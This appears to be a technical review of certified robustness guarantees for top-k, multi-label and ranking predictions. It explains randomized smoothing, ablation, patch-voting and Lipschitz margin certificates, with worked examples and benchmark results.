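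The simpler method, BinoCP, estimates only the lower bound for l and assumes that any rival could have all the remaining probability. SimuEM uses the Bonferroni correction to compute a separate bound for every label. Two standard methods for simultaneous intervals were unsuitable. Goodman's method requires an expected count of at least five for every label, and many of ImageNet's 1,000 labels rarely appear for a given image. Sison and Glaz's method achieves the stated confidence only approximately, so the true confidence could be slightly lower than a proof requires.

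The certificate also needs an upper bound on the total probability of each group S_t. The sum of the individual upper bounds is valid but can be too high, even exceeding one. Since the probability of l is at least its lower bound, the total for any group of rivals is at most one minus that lower bound. The algorithm uses the smaller of these two bounds.

In the cat example, suppose that 100,000 noisy copies produce 50,000 votes for cat and 25,000 each for fox and dog, with α = 0.001 and 1,000 possible labels. For k = 2, SimuEM gives a radius of about 0.206 and BinoCP about 0.209, while the exact probabilities would give 0.215. BinoCP does slightly better because it uses the whole error rate for one bound, and fox and dog do have all the remaining votes. For k = 1, SimuEM gives 0.159, but BinoCP certifies nothing, because its bound allows a single rival to have just over half the probability.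 In the experiments, SimuEM was better at small radii and BinoCP at large ones, where l has so much of the probability that the split among its rivals hardly matters.

The equation has no closed-form solution for t > 1, so the algorithm solves it numerically. For each t, it starts with an interval that contains the solution and repeatedly halves it until it is narrower than 0.00001. It keeps the lower end, so it never overestimates the radius. It then returns the largest of the k radii, or abstains if none is positive.

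*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a trade-off between the number of samples, the chance α of claiming robustness that does not exist, and the chance of missing real robustness. A defender who saves time by using fewer samples without raising α will therefore miss more labels that are safe.

Finding the labels in the smoothed classifier's top-k set also requires sampling. Jia and colleagues' procedure ranks the labels by votes, tests whether each of the first k is significantly ahead of the next, and abstains if any test fails. This is stricter than necessary. With k = 5, for example, a near-tie between second and third place makes it abstain, even though both labels belong to the set in either order.

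### The first results

On ImageNet, Jia and colleagues report the following certified top-k accuracies at a radius of 0.5, meaning the shares of test images whose true labels have a certified radius of at least 0.5:

| k | Certified top-k accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 57.8% |
| 5 | 62.8% |

The base classifier was a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that Cohen and colleagues had already trained. The noise level was σ = 0.5, and each certificate used 100,000 noisy copies with α = 0.001. Five labels is a short list out of 1,000, so the rise from 46.6% to 62.8% is a real gain for a small loss of precision. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at the same radius rose from 45.2% for k = 1 to 58.8% for k = 2 and 67.2% for k = 3, but three labels chosen at random from the ten available would contain the true one 30% of the time.

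On ImageNet, a larger k helped about as much under attack as without one, judging by the gaps between the curves for different k. On CIFAR-10, these gaps were narrower under attack and shrank further as the radius grew.

Allowing for false certificates makes little difference. With 500 test images, the number Cohen and colleagues used on ImageNet, Jia and colleagues' lower bound reduces 62.8% to about 62.0% with 99% confidence. The choice of test images matters more, because a result near 63% on 500 images has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points.

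These are the first results for top-k smoothing, and they can be improved. They were not the best available in 2019 at this radius, since Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images for k = 1 with σ = 0.25. The theorem applies to any base classifier, so a network that recognises noisy images better will raise certified accuracy.

### Changing a few pixels

An ℓ2 ball poorly describes an adversary who can change a few pixels by any amount. With three colour channels scaled from 0 to 1, changing five pixels can move an image by up to √15, or about 3.9, in ℓ2 distance. An ℓ2 certificate for that radius must also cover every change of that size spread over the whole image, which makes it much harder to obtain.

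Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, certify directly against perturbations measured by the ℓ0 norm, the number of pixels that differ. Their method builds on randomized ablation, which Levine and Feizi introduced for single labels in 2019. Randomized ablation keeps m randomly chosen pixels out of d and replaces the rest with a fixed value, instead of adding noise. The base classifier labels many of these ablated copies, and the smoothed classifier returns the k most frequent labels.

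If a copy contains none of the changed pixels, it is the same whether it comes from the original image or the perturbed one, so it gets the same label. When the adversary changes r pixels, the probability that a copy contains at least one of them is

q(r) = 1 − C(d − r, m) / C(d, m),

where C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m pixels from d. No label, and no group of labels, can gain or lose more than q(r). Replacing the Gaussian bounds with this one gives the condition for l to stay in the top k:

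p_l − q(r) > min over t = 1, …, k of (p(S_t) + q(r)) / t.

The certified radius is the largest number of pixels r that satisfies it.

When each copy keeps 1,000 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, each changed pixel has about a 2% chance of appearing in a given copy. With the same label probabilities as before (0.5 for cat and 0.25 each for fox and dog), the condition for k = 1 requires q(r) < 0.125, which certifies up to six changed pixels. For k = 2, the joint limit requires only q(r) < 1/6, which certifies up to nine.

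The certificate is exactly tight for k = 1. For k > 1, it is "almost" tight, meaning that nobody can improve the radius by more than one pixel without further assumptions about the base classifier. The gap arises because an image has only finitely many ablated copies. The Gaussian proof shifts a band until it has exactly the required probability, but the probability of a set of ablated copies changes in steps, so an exact match may not exist.

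The experiments used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, 500 test images and 100,000 ablated copies of each image. When the adversary could change any five pixels, certified top-3 accuracy on ImageNet was 69.2%. The 2019 ℓ2 certificate, converted to pixels, gave 9.0%, even though Jia and colleagues chose the best of several noise levels for it. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 78.0% and 0.4%. For k = 1, replacing Levine and Feizi's estimate with SimuEM raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 58.6% to 60.8%, so part of the improvement for single labels came from better statistical estimation.

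Keeping more pixels makes the copies easier to recognise, which raises accuracy on unattacked images, but each changed pixel then appears in more copies, which limits how many changed pixels the guarantee can cover. With 1,000 pixels kept on ImageNet, even a label that wins every vote is guaranteed to stay in the top 1 only up to 34 changed pixels, and in the top 3 only up to 68. A sticker that covers 2% of the image changes about 1,000 pixels.

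### Patches

A patch attack changes every pixel in one connected region, such as the area covered by a sticker on a product, and leaves the rest unchanged. The adversary can choose where to put the patch. Because the changed pixels are next to each other, a defender can tolerate many more of them than if they were scattered.

Voting defences use this by showing the base classifier one narrow part of the image at a time. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a version in which each copy of the image shows only a vertical strip 19 pixels wide from an original of 224 by 224 pixels. The base classifier casts one vote on each of the 224 copies, and the defence returns the labels with the most votes. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 50 copies, and the certificate assumes that the adversary controls all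 50 votes. The defender classifies every copy instead of sampling them, so the guarantee holds with certainty.

According to Zhou and colleagues, Clipped BagNet (CBN), from 2020, and PatchGuard, from 2021, were the only defences before 2025 that could certify top-k predictions against patches on datasets as large as ImageNet. Both compare the true label with one rival at a time. For each possible patch position, they count the clean votes, which come from copies that the patch does not touch. The true label is certain to keep its clean votes, while each rival could add to its own clean votes one vote from every copy that the patch touches. The true label is certified for the top k if, at every patch position, fewer than k rivals could match or exceed its clean votes.

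The rule is sound, but it counts the same votes toward every rival at once. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, 17 copies produce nine votes for "panda", four for "dog" and four for "cat", and a patch touches three of the panda copies, leaving panda with six clean votes. The pairwise rule allows dog and cat to reach seven votes each, so it certifies panda only for the top 3, which is trivial with three labels. But the adversary would need six votes to bring both to seven, and has only three. With 1,000 labels, the rule in effect gives the adversary 999 times as many votes as the patch controls.

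Checking every way of distributing the votes would remove the error, but there are too many to check. Zhou and colleagues' method, CostCert, instead calculates the fewest votes an attacker would need to push the true label out of the top k. It first counts the rivals that already have at least as many clean votes as the true label. It then adds the closest remaining rivals until there are k in total, and sums the votes these added rivals would need to tie with the true label. If, at every patch position, this sum exceeds the number of votes the patch can control, the true label stays in the top k. In the example, dog and cat each need two votes to tie with panda. The total is four and the patch controls three, so panda is certified for the top 2.

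CostCert certifies every image that the pairwise rule certifies, and some others. For k = 1 the two certify the same images, because an attacker has to push only one rival label above the true label. The following table gives certified top-k accuracy on ImageNet for a square patch covering 2% of the image. All three methods use the same vision transformer as the base classifier.

| k | Pairwise rule | PatchGuard | CostCert |
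|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0% | 43.5% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 47.2% | 52.5% | 52.8% |
| 3 | 49.8% | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| 5 | 52.1% | 62.2% | 66.4% |

PatchGuard does better than the plain pairwise rule because it discards some votes from neighbouring copies before counting the rest, which limits how much a patch can add to any label. This masking step gives it the best result for k = 1, but it also removes uncorrupted votes and depends on an assumed patch size. Without an attack, PatchGuard's top-5 accuracy is 85.1%, compared with 87.7% for the other two.

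The PatchGuard figures come from Zhou and colleagues' own implementation, because the code for PatchGuard's top-k certificate was not public. The original PatchGuard paper, which used a ResNet, reported 52.9% for k = 5 at this patch size, almost ten points lower than the vision transformer version. Much of the progress in certified top-k accuracy may therefore come from better base classifiers. CBN's published figure was 10%.

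Overcounting weakens certificates most when patches are large. A patch 96 pixels wide covers 18% of the image and touches up to 114 of the 224 copies. For 2,365 ImageNet images, every copy voted for the true label, so at least 110 of those votes remain after such an attack. The pairwise rule counts all 114 votes separately for each of the 999 rivals, as if every rival could overtake the true label at once, and so certifies nothing better than the top 1,000. The adversary can lift one rival to 110 votes, but lifting two would take 220, and it controls at most 114. CostCert therefore certifies all these images for the top 2. At this patch size, PatchGuard's certified accuracy was zero on all three datasets in the study, even for k = 10, while CostCert certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of images, depending on the dataset and on whether k was 5 or 10.

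Many images need a larger k as the patch grows. For a photograph of a marmot, CostCert and PatchGuard both certified that the label would stay first (k = 1) against a patch 16 pixels wide. At 48 pixels, CostCert needed k = 4 and PatchGuard needed k = 7. At 80 pixels, CostCert needed k = 11, and PatchGuard needed the full list of labels.

CostCert's extra precision takes little computation. After the votes were collected, analysing all 50,000 validation images took 1,048 seconds. The experiments covered only a single square patch. For k = 1, newer defences that mask parts of the image certify more than voting does, but their proofs require the model to predict the true label on every masked copy, and Zhou and colleagues see no way to extend them to larger k.

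## Keeping the set unchanged and keeping other labels out

Jia and colleagues' certificate guarantees only that one specified label stays in the set of k returned labels. A user who doesn't know which of the k labels is correct needs a guarantee that all of them stay, and a user worried about a particular mistake needs a guarantee that certain labels stay out.

### Why a larger k can be harder to certify

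A logit is a network's raw score for a label, before any scaling into something like a probability. Fᵏ(x) is the set of k labels with the highest logits at x. Top-k invariance means that Fᵏ(x̃) = Fᵏ(x) for every x̃ within distance ε of x.

Suppose an image has logits of 5 for cat, 2 for fox and 1.9 for dog, and perturbations in the ball can move each logit by up to 0.5. The cat logit stays at or above 4.5 and the other two cannot exceed 2.5, so the top-1 set cannot change. But the fox logit could fall to 1.5 while the dog logit rises to 2.4, which would change the top-2 set from {cat, fox} to {cat, dog}.

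A label in first place is also in the top two, so a classifier's top-2 accuracy is at least as high as its top-1 accuracy. Similarly, for inclusion, a label that is certain to stay first is certain to stay in the top two. Invariance instead depends on the gap between the labels just inside the set and those just outside it, and a wide gap after first place does not imply a wide gap after second, or vice versa. With logits of 5, 4.9 and 2, a small perturbation could swap the first two labels, which would change the top-1 set but not the top-2 set. Leino and Fredrikson conclude that top-k invariance is not a relaxation of single-label robustness, although top-k accuracy is a relaxation of ordinary accuracy.

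### Choosing k for each image

Their alternative, relaxed top-K robustness, requires the top-k set to stay the same for at least one k from 1 to K. For K = 2, both images above qualify, the first with {cat} and the second with the two labels that score 5 and 4.9. Any image with single-label robustness also qualifies, since k = 1 is allowed. K must be smaller than the number of labels because the full label set never changes, so every image would otherwise qualify.

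The printed definition requires only that for every x̃ in the ball there is some k ≤ K with Fᵏ(x̃) = Fᵏ(x), so k may depend on the perturbation, but the surrounding prose and the proof of the certificate use a single k for the whole ball.

The two versions of the definition differ when the logits are 2, 1.8 and 1.6 and an adversary can move each one independently by up to 0.15. The adversary can swap the first two labels, which changes the top-1 set, or the last two, which changes the top-2 set. It can't change both sets at once, because the third label can reach only 1.75 and the first never falls below 1.85. Every perturbed input therefore has the same top-k set as the clean input for at least one of k = 1 and k = 2. The image satisfies the printed definition for K = 2, because that definition lets k depend on the perturbation. But neither {first} nor {first, second} stays the same under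 every perturbation. A defender has to choose a set without knowing the perturbation, so only the version with a fixed k is useful.

The certificate guarantees that the top-k set doesn't change for the certified k, but not that the defender will choose the same k for every input. If the defender returns the smallest set it can certify, a clean image might get {cat}, while a perturbed copy closer to the boundary gets {cat, fox}. Both certificates are correct, since cat is the top label at both inputs.

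### Approving some confusions in advance

Relaxed robustness accepts any group of labels, even an absurd one such as {leopard, bus}. Affinity robustness adds a list of approved groups, called affinity sets. An image passes if, for some k, its top-k set is invariant and lies inside one approved group. This is stricter than relaxed top-K robustness with K equal to the size of the largest group, but easier to satisfy than single-label robustness as long as every label belongs to some group. It also guarantees that no label outside the approved group can enter the certified set.

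Leino and Fredrikson illustrate this with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues one of five advisories, from "hard left" through "clear of conflict" to "hard right". An earlier safety property allowed the advisory to shift by at most one step under perturbation. They capture that property by making each pair of adjacent advisories an affinity set. At a radius of 0.010, their network gave a correct and certified answer on 74.9% of test inputs and rejected 19.5%. A formal-methods tool published in 2018 took an average of 7.6 hours for each input it could certify and timed out after 12 hours on 16% of inputs, whereas the new certificate took one pass through the network. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Leino and Fredrikson trained their own network to be certifiable. Their network agreed with the public ACAS Xu network that supplied the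 labels on only 85.8% of inputs, counting adjacent advisories as agreement.

### The margin certificate

The certificate extends the Lipschitz bound for single labels. Let fⱼ(x) be the logit of label j, and let Lⱼᵢ be a Lipschitz constant of the lead fⱼ − fᵢ. Moving the input a distance of at most ε can then shrink the lead by at most εLⱼᵢ.

For a given k, the defender takes every pair of a label j inside the top-k set and a label i outside it, and finds the smallest lead left after the worst perturbation:

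mₖ(x) = min over j inside, i outside of [fⱼ(x) − fᵢ(x) − εLⱼᵢ].

If mₖ(x) is positive, no label outside the top-k set can overtake one inside it anywhere in the ball, so the set cannot change. The defender computes mₖ(x) for each k up to K and takes the largest value, m(x). A positive m(x) proves relaxed top-K robustness. For affinity robustness, the defender considers only k whose top-k set fits inside an approved group.

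In the first example, each logit can move by 0.5, so a lead can shrink by 1. With logits of 5, 2 and 1.9, m₁ = 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 and m₂ = 2 − 1.9 − 1 = −0.9. With logits of 5, 4.9 and 2, m₁ = −0.9 and m₂ = 1.9. Both images pass for K = 2, but the second would fail a single-label certificate.

A single Lipschitz constant often covers all pairs of labels. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks of this kind, gives the single-label version for the ℓ2 norm. If the logit vector has Lipschitz constant L, the difference between any two logits has a constant of at most √2·L. The same bound certifies a top-k set up to a radius equal to the gap between the kth and (k+1)th logits divided by √2·L. For L = 1 and the usual benchmark radius of 36/255 (about 0.141), the gap has to exceed 0.2. Relaxed certification then requires one such gap between consecutive logits among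 the K + 1 highest.

Leino and Fredrikson build the test into the network as an extra "reject" output, whose score is the highest logit minus m(x). This score exceeds every label's logit exactly when m(x) is negative. In the second example with K = 1, the reject score is 5 + 0.9 = 5.9, so the network abstains. With K = 2, it is 5 − 1.9 = 3.1, so the network returns its set. With the extra output, a standard classification loss also penalises the network for rejecting a training image, so training pushes the logits apart in at least one of the K places where a large enough gap would prevent rejection.

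The guarantee holds only if the bounds on the Lipschitz constants are valid. Leino and Fredrikson compute a bound by multiplying the spectral norms of the layers, where a layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. They estimate each norm with the power method, which repeatedly applies the layer to a vector and measures the growth. If the product is too large, the network only rejects some safe images. But the power method approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. Leino and Fredrikson use two iterations per batch in training and run the method to convergence before evaluation, which reduces this error.

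According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, the single-label method on which relaxed certification builds. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42% of the MNIST test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded more often than a correct certificate would allow. One remedy is Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) uses it in a certifier whose own code comes with a correctness proof. At a radius of 0.3 on MNIST, its certified accuracy was 0.3 percentage points below the best unverified result of 95.7%, but on CIFAR-10 it was about 30 points below the most advanced models.

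### What relaxing the guarantee gained

Leino and Fredrikson tested their small networks, which had two or three convolutional blocks, on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet, and EuroSAT, a set of satellite images covering ten types of land use. All results are for an ℓ2 radius of 0.141. The figures are averages over ten runs, except the single-label result on Tiny-ImageNet, which comes from an earlier paper. An image counts as certified and correct if its true label is in the largest set that the network can certify for k ≤ K. Accuracy without an attack is measured by each network's own criterion, such as top-5 accuracy for K = 5.

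| Dataset | Guarantee | Certified and correct | Rejected | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Single label | 74.9% | 20.4% | 86.2% |
| EuroSAT | Relaxed, K = 3 | 90.8% | 7.3% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Single label | 28.1% | 64.0% | 47.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Relaxed, K = 5 | 36.0% | 56.2% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Affinity (related labels) | 32.3% | 59.9% | 52.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Single label | 22.4% | 63.9% | 34.6% |
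| Tiny-ImageNet | Relaxed, K = 5 | 27.7% | 44.7% | 53.7% |

Part of the gain comes from the easier criterion, since a set of up to five labels is more likely to contain the right one. Lower rejection rates can also mislead, because a certified set may not include the true label. On Tiny-ImageNet, the relaxed network certified 19 percentage points more images than the single-label one, but the share that was both certified and correct rose by only five points. Most of the increase came from images whose certified sets omitted the true label, a share that doubled from 14% to 28%. On CIFAR-100, this share stayed at about 8%, and on EuroSAT it fell from 5% to 2%.

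EuroSAT benefits most because its labels overlap. Each image has one official label, but a picture labelled "highway" often also shows fields or houses. The single-label network rejected 39% of the highway images in the test set. The relaxed network certified 72% of those rejected images, often with a sensible set such as highway and annual crop. Training cannot make a single label robust when two labels are equally right, so this part of the rejection rate is due to the data. An affinity version that let any label share a set with "highway" and "river", and let the two crop labels share a set, reached 81.9%. These few permitted combinations thus account for 44% of the improvement.

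One could test whether the relaxed objective also trains better networks by scoring the single-label network by the relaxed criterion and seeing how much of the gain remains. Leino and Fredrikson offer less direct evidence. On CIFAR-100, the relaxed network certified a single label for 5% of the images that the single-label network rejected, or about 3% of the test set. The easier criterion cannot explain these cases, but the net effect is unknown without a count of the images that lost a single-label certificate under the relaxed network.

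The affinity results are stronger evidence. CIFAR-100 groups its labels into 20 superclasses of five related labels each. For 22% of the images that the relaxed network certified, the certified set did not fit into one superclass. If the affinity network had simply rejected those images too, the rejection rate would have risen from the relaxed network's 56.2% to about 65.8%, but it rose only to 59.9%. Training with the superclasses evidently made the network better at separating labels from different groups, although some of those images might also have had a smaller safe set that did fit.

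### Lipschitz networks since 2021

Better networks have since brought larger gains than relaxing the guarantee did. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) certified a single correct label on 44.1% of CIFAR-100 images and 35.0% of Tiny-ImageNet images at the same radius of 0.141. Both figures exceed the relaxed results from 2021, even though the guarantee is stricter. Using a larger network and adding images from a generative model to the training data raised the CIFAR-100 figure to 55.2%. On Tiny-ImageNet, *LipShiFT* (2025) reports 37.0% for an older architecture trained with generated images.

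LipNeXt uses orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without stretching it. Each layer then has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so multiplying the constants gives a bound that is only slightly loose, even for a deep network. Earlier methods computed such matrices from unconstrained parameters at every training step, which was slow. Hu and colleagues update the matrices in a way that keeps them orthogonal, which let them train networks with up to two billion parameters. The largest network certified 41.2% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.141, compared with 35.0% for the 2023 method mentioned earlier. This is about 15 percentage points below the smoothing result from the same comparison.

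The gap is about the same at a radius of 1, where LipNeXt certified 22.4% of ImageNet images and Cohen and colleagues certified 37% with smoothing in 2019. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) argues that Lipschitz networks' limited capacity prevents them from learning large margins. The certified accuracy of its network on CIFAR-10 falls from 70.6% at a radius of 0.141 to 42.5% at 0.424. LipNeXt also trains in low-precision arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues caution that its Lipschitz constant therefore depends on rounding throughout the pipeline. These are all single-label results, but the margin certificate for sets uses only the logits and the Lipschitz constant, so it would apply to these networks unchanged.

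### Keeping a document out of the top K

Guaranteeing that one label stays out of the top-k set does not require the whole set to stay unchanged. Label i stays out if at least k other labels lead it by more than any perturbation in the ball can close. For example, if the image with logits of 5 for cat, 2 for fox and 1.9 for dog also has a logit of −1 for truck, all three animals lead truck by more than 1, a gap that no perturbation in the ball can close. Truck therefore cannot enter the top-2 set, even though that set may change from {cat, fox} to {cat, dog}.

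Exclusion matters most in search engines, because the owner of a low-ranked page has a motive to rewrite it to reach the first results. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022) calls a ranking certified top-K robust if no document below position K can enter the top K when an attacker replaces some of its words. Its method, CertDR, covers only synonym replacements and requires the defender to know the attacker's synonym list. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allows any replacement words, up to R per document.

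Their method hides random words. For a document of T words, the ranker sees many copies that each show w randomly chosen words and mask the rest, and the document's smoothed score is its average score over the copies, on a scale from 0 to 1. As in randomized ablation, the attack affects only the copies that show a changed word, and for R changed words their share is

q = 1 − C(T − R, w) / C(T, w).

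Each of these copies gains at most 1, so the attack raises the smoothed score by at most q. If the Kth document's score exceeds that of every lower-ranked document by more than q, none of those documents can enter the top K. The proof holds even if the attacker rewrites all the lower-ranked documents at once, because the Kth document's score stays fixed.

Liu and colleagues tighten the bound by multiplying q by β, the attacked document's average score on the copies that show a changed word. That step is valid, but β depends on words the attacker has not yet chosen, and they only estimate it by sampling. They also multiply by 1/C(T, w), which is an error. For example, in a two-word document whose words each score 0 when shown alone, an attacker could replace one word with a word that scores 1. If each copy shows one word, the smoothed score rises from 0 to 1/2, but the printed bound allows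 a rise of only 1/4. The extra factor makes the bound more than 10¹⁴ times too small for a 58-word passage (the average length in their main dataset) with 30% of the words masked.

The published algorithm contains the same factor, so the certified rates are reported but not proven. Liu and colleagues report that 58% of queries were certified for the top 10, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. They also report certifying over 20% of the top-10 candidates against changes to up to 30% of a document's words. This second claim is demanding under the valid bound, where β = 1. If each copy shows six of 58 words and the attacker changes 17 (about 30%), q is 0.89, so the tenth document would have to lead the eleventh by 0.89 on a scale that ends at 1.

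Masking makes known attacks less successful, and the evidence for this does not depend on the bound. On the TREC 2019 search benchmark, inserting query words into a document succeeded in 92.9% of cases against an undefended ranker based on the language model BERT. Masking 60% of the words reduced this to 33.3%. Ranking quality dropped slightly, with the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 when the first result is always relevant, falling from 87.1 to 83.6.

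Proving that a bad document stays out of a ranked list is a different problem from proving that a good one stays in. If an attacker can rewrite only one low-ranked page, the first nine of ten results stay in the list without any certificate, because one newcomer can displace only the tenth. A certificate is needed to prove that the rewritten page stays out, which also proves that the tenth result stays in, since the list has a fixed length. This proof assumes that the good documents themselves are unaltered. An image classifier has no such protection, because one perturbation can lower the correct label's score and raise its rivals' scores at the same time.

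## How many true labels survive in a multi-label prediction

When an image has several true labels, a defender wants to know how many of them are certain to stay in the prediction set. Certifying each label separately and counting the successes often underestimates this number, because an adversary who can remove either "car" or "bicycle" from the prediction set for a street photograph may be unable to remove both with one perturbation.

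*Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (2024) gives an example in which an attack removes "bicycle" but fails to remove "vehicle" and "wheeled vehicle" at perturbation sizes below 0.2. A different attack might still remove them. The first defences for multi-label classifiers were only empirical. Melacci and colleagues proposed one that used known relations between labels to detect attacks, but they also showed that an attacker who exploits the same relations can break it. Jia, Qu and Gong then published MultiGuard, which certifies how many true labels survive.

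### Certified intersection size

The certified intersection size at radius R is the largest e for which the certificate proves that the prediction contains at least e of the input's true labels under every perturbation of size R or less.

For a classifier that returns k labels, Jia, Qu and Gong use e to define certified versions of precision, recall and F1. Certified top-k precision is e/k, the share of returned labels guaranteed to be true. Certified top-k recall is e/d, the share of true labels guaranteed to be returned. Certified top-k F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2e/(d + k). With two true labels (d = 2), k = 3 and e = 1, precision is 33%, recall is 50% and F1 is 40%. The score for a test set is the average over its images.

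### Deriving the certificate

MultiGuard smooths a base classifier that returns a fixed number of labels, k′, for every noisy copy of the input. A label's probability is the chance that it is among those k′ labels, so the probabilities add up to k′ instead of one. The smoothed classifier returns the k labels with the highest probabilities. k and k′ can differ, so the base classifier can return one label per copy while the smoothed classifier returns three, for example.

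The proof starts by assuming that a perturbation leaves fewer than e of the d true labels in the predicted set of k labels. Then at least d − e + 1 true labels are missing, and at least k − e + 1 of the returned labels are false. Every returned label is at least as likely as every missing one, so the most likely of these missing true labels is no more likely than the least likely of these false ones. If the defender can rule this out for all groups of d − e + 1 true labels and k − e + 1 false labels, at least e true labels survive.

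Checking the least likely true labels and the most likely false ones is enough, because these groups suit the adversary best. Let the true labels have probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ p_d before the attack, and the false labels q₁ ≥ q₂ ≥ …, and let s = k − e + 1. The true group is then labels e to d, and the false group is labels 1 to s.

The smoothing bound for a single label implies that, under perturbation, the most likely label in the true group has a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_e) − R/σ), and the least likely label in the false group has a probability of at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_s) + R/σ).

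Bounding several labels together gives more limits. If u true labels have total probability P, they fill an average share P/k′ of the k′ places in the base classifier's output over the noise. Because this share is always between 0 and 1, the smoothing bound applies to its average, and the labels' total probability after the attack is at least k′Φ(Φ⁻¹(P/k′) − R/σ). The most likely of them has probability at least 1/u of this bound. By the same reasoning, the least likely of v false labels with total probability Q has probability at most 1/v of k′Φ(Φ⁻¹(Q/k′) + R/σ) after the attack. Jia, Qu and Gong derive both limits from a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma that handles several functions at once.

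At least e true labels therefore survive if

max { Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_e) − R/σ), max over u of (k′/u) Φ(Φ⁻¹(P_u/k′) − R/σ) }

is greater than

min { Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_s) + R/σ), min over v of (k′/v) Φ(Φ⁻¹(Q_v/k′) + R/σ) }.

Here u runs from 1 to d − e + 1, and P_u is the total probability of the u most likely labels in the true group. Similarly, v runs from 1 to s, and Q_v is the total for the v least likely labels in the false group. (The paper's appendix twice prints a maximum over v where the proof needs a minimum.)

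A larger e lowers the first expression and raises the second, so if the condition fails for one value of e, it fails for all larger values. The defender can use binary search between 1 and the smaller of d and k to find the largest e that satisfies the condition. If the condition fails for e = 1, the certified intersection size is 0.

Two earlier certificates are special cases of this one. With one true label and k′ = 1, only the false labels need a joint bound, and the condition reduces to the 2019 certificate for keeping one label among the top k. If k is also 1, it reduces to Cohen and colleagues' certificate for a single prediction.

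The joint bounds improve on the single-label bounds only for groups of more than k′ labels. If k′ = 2, the base classifier might return {A, B} on some copies and {C, D} on all others. A and B then always appear together, so an attack that lowers the probability of one lowers the other equally. If k′ = 1, the classifier cannot return both A and B on the same copy, so to lower both, the adversary has to change the output on copies where it returns A and on copies where it returns B.

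### Two examples

Let σ = 0.5 and k = k′ = 1, and suppose that the base classifier returns the true labels A and B with probability 0.4 each and the false label C with probability 0.2. A and B each have a radius of 0 when certified separately, because they tie for first place and the smallest perturbation can put either one ahead. But if an adversary replaces A with B, the set still contains a true label.

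MultiGuard compares the true labels only with false ones. With single-label bounds, the true label A is guaranteed to outrank the false label C up to a radius of 0.25 × (Φ⁻¹(0.4) − Φ⁻¹(0.2)) = 0.147, so a true label ranks first up to that radius.

The joint bound extends this radius to 0.205. A and B start with a total probability of 0.8 and keep at least Φ(0.842 − R/σ), so the more probable of the two has at least half of that. C can reach at most 1 − Φ(0.842 − R/σ). The two limits are equal when A and B together have 2/3, which happens at R = 0.205, where all three labels could have a probability of 1/3. At this distance, either A or B alone could fall to 0.253, but they could not both do so, because their total would then be 0.507, which is below the minimum of 2/3.

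The certified intersection size can also fall in steps as the radius grows. Let k = 2, and replace C with two false labels, C and D, each with a probability of 0.1. Certifying A and B separately now gives each a radius of 0.257, so the separate count drops from two to zero at that radius. MultiGuard also certifies both labels up to 0.257, but guarantees that at least one survives up to 0.421. To remove both, the adversary would have to make C and D at least as probable as A and B. The base classifier would then return a false label on at least half of all noisy copies, up from a fifth before the attack.

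These radii assume exact label probabilities. In practice, the defender estimates bounds on the probabilities from noisy copies, as for the top-k certificate, except that the total probability of any group of false labels is capped at k′ minus the sum of the true labels' lower bounds. In the first example, if 1,000 noisy copies split 400, 400 and 200 and the error rate is 0.001, the joint radius falls from 0.205 to about 0.10. With 100,000 copies in the same proportions, it is about 0.19.

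### Results on VOC 2007

Jia, Qu and Gong tested MultiGuard on 500 images from VOC 2007, a collection of photographs labelled with 20 types of object. They trained the base classifier on noisy images, which substantially improved the certified scores. They used a noise level of σ = 0.5, k′ = 1, k = 3 and 1,000 noisy copies per image. For comparison, they used the 2019 top-k certificate to compute a radius for each true label and counted the labels whose radius exceeded R. The table below gives the certified scores at R = 0.5.

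| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k certificate, one label at a time | 24.3% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| MultiGuard without joint bounds | 23.6% | 48.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiGuard | 31.3% | 66.4% | 42.6% |

Since k = 3, a precision of 31.3% means MultiGuard guarantees an average of 0.94 true labels per image, compared with 0.73 for separate certification. A classifier that always returned the same three randomly chosen labels would have an expected certified recall of 15% at any radius, far below MultiGuard's 66.4%.

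The whole gain should come from images with several true labels, because with k′ = 1 the two methods are identical for images with only one. Jia, Qu and Gong report 2.5 objects per image, but the precision and recall figures fit an average of about 1.4 different labels, presumably because two people in a photograph count as two objects but only one label. If that average is right, fewer than half of the images have more than one label, and for those MultiGuard guarantees at least 0.4 more labels on average than separate certification does.

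Without joint bounds, MultiGuard did slightly worse than the older method. This ablation removes the joint bounds on both true and false labels, but the older certificate already had the one on false labels. The result therefore shows that joint bounds matter a great deal, but not how much of the improvement comes from the new bound on true labels. Removing only the new bound would measure its contribution.

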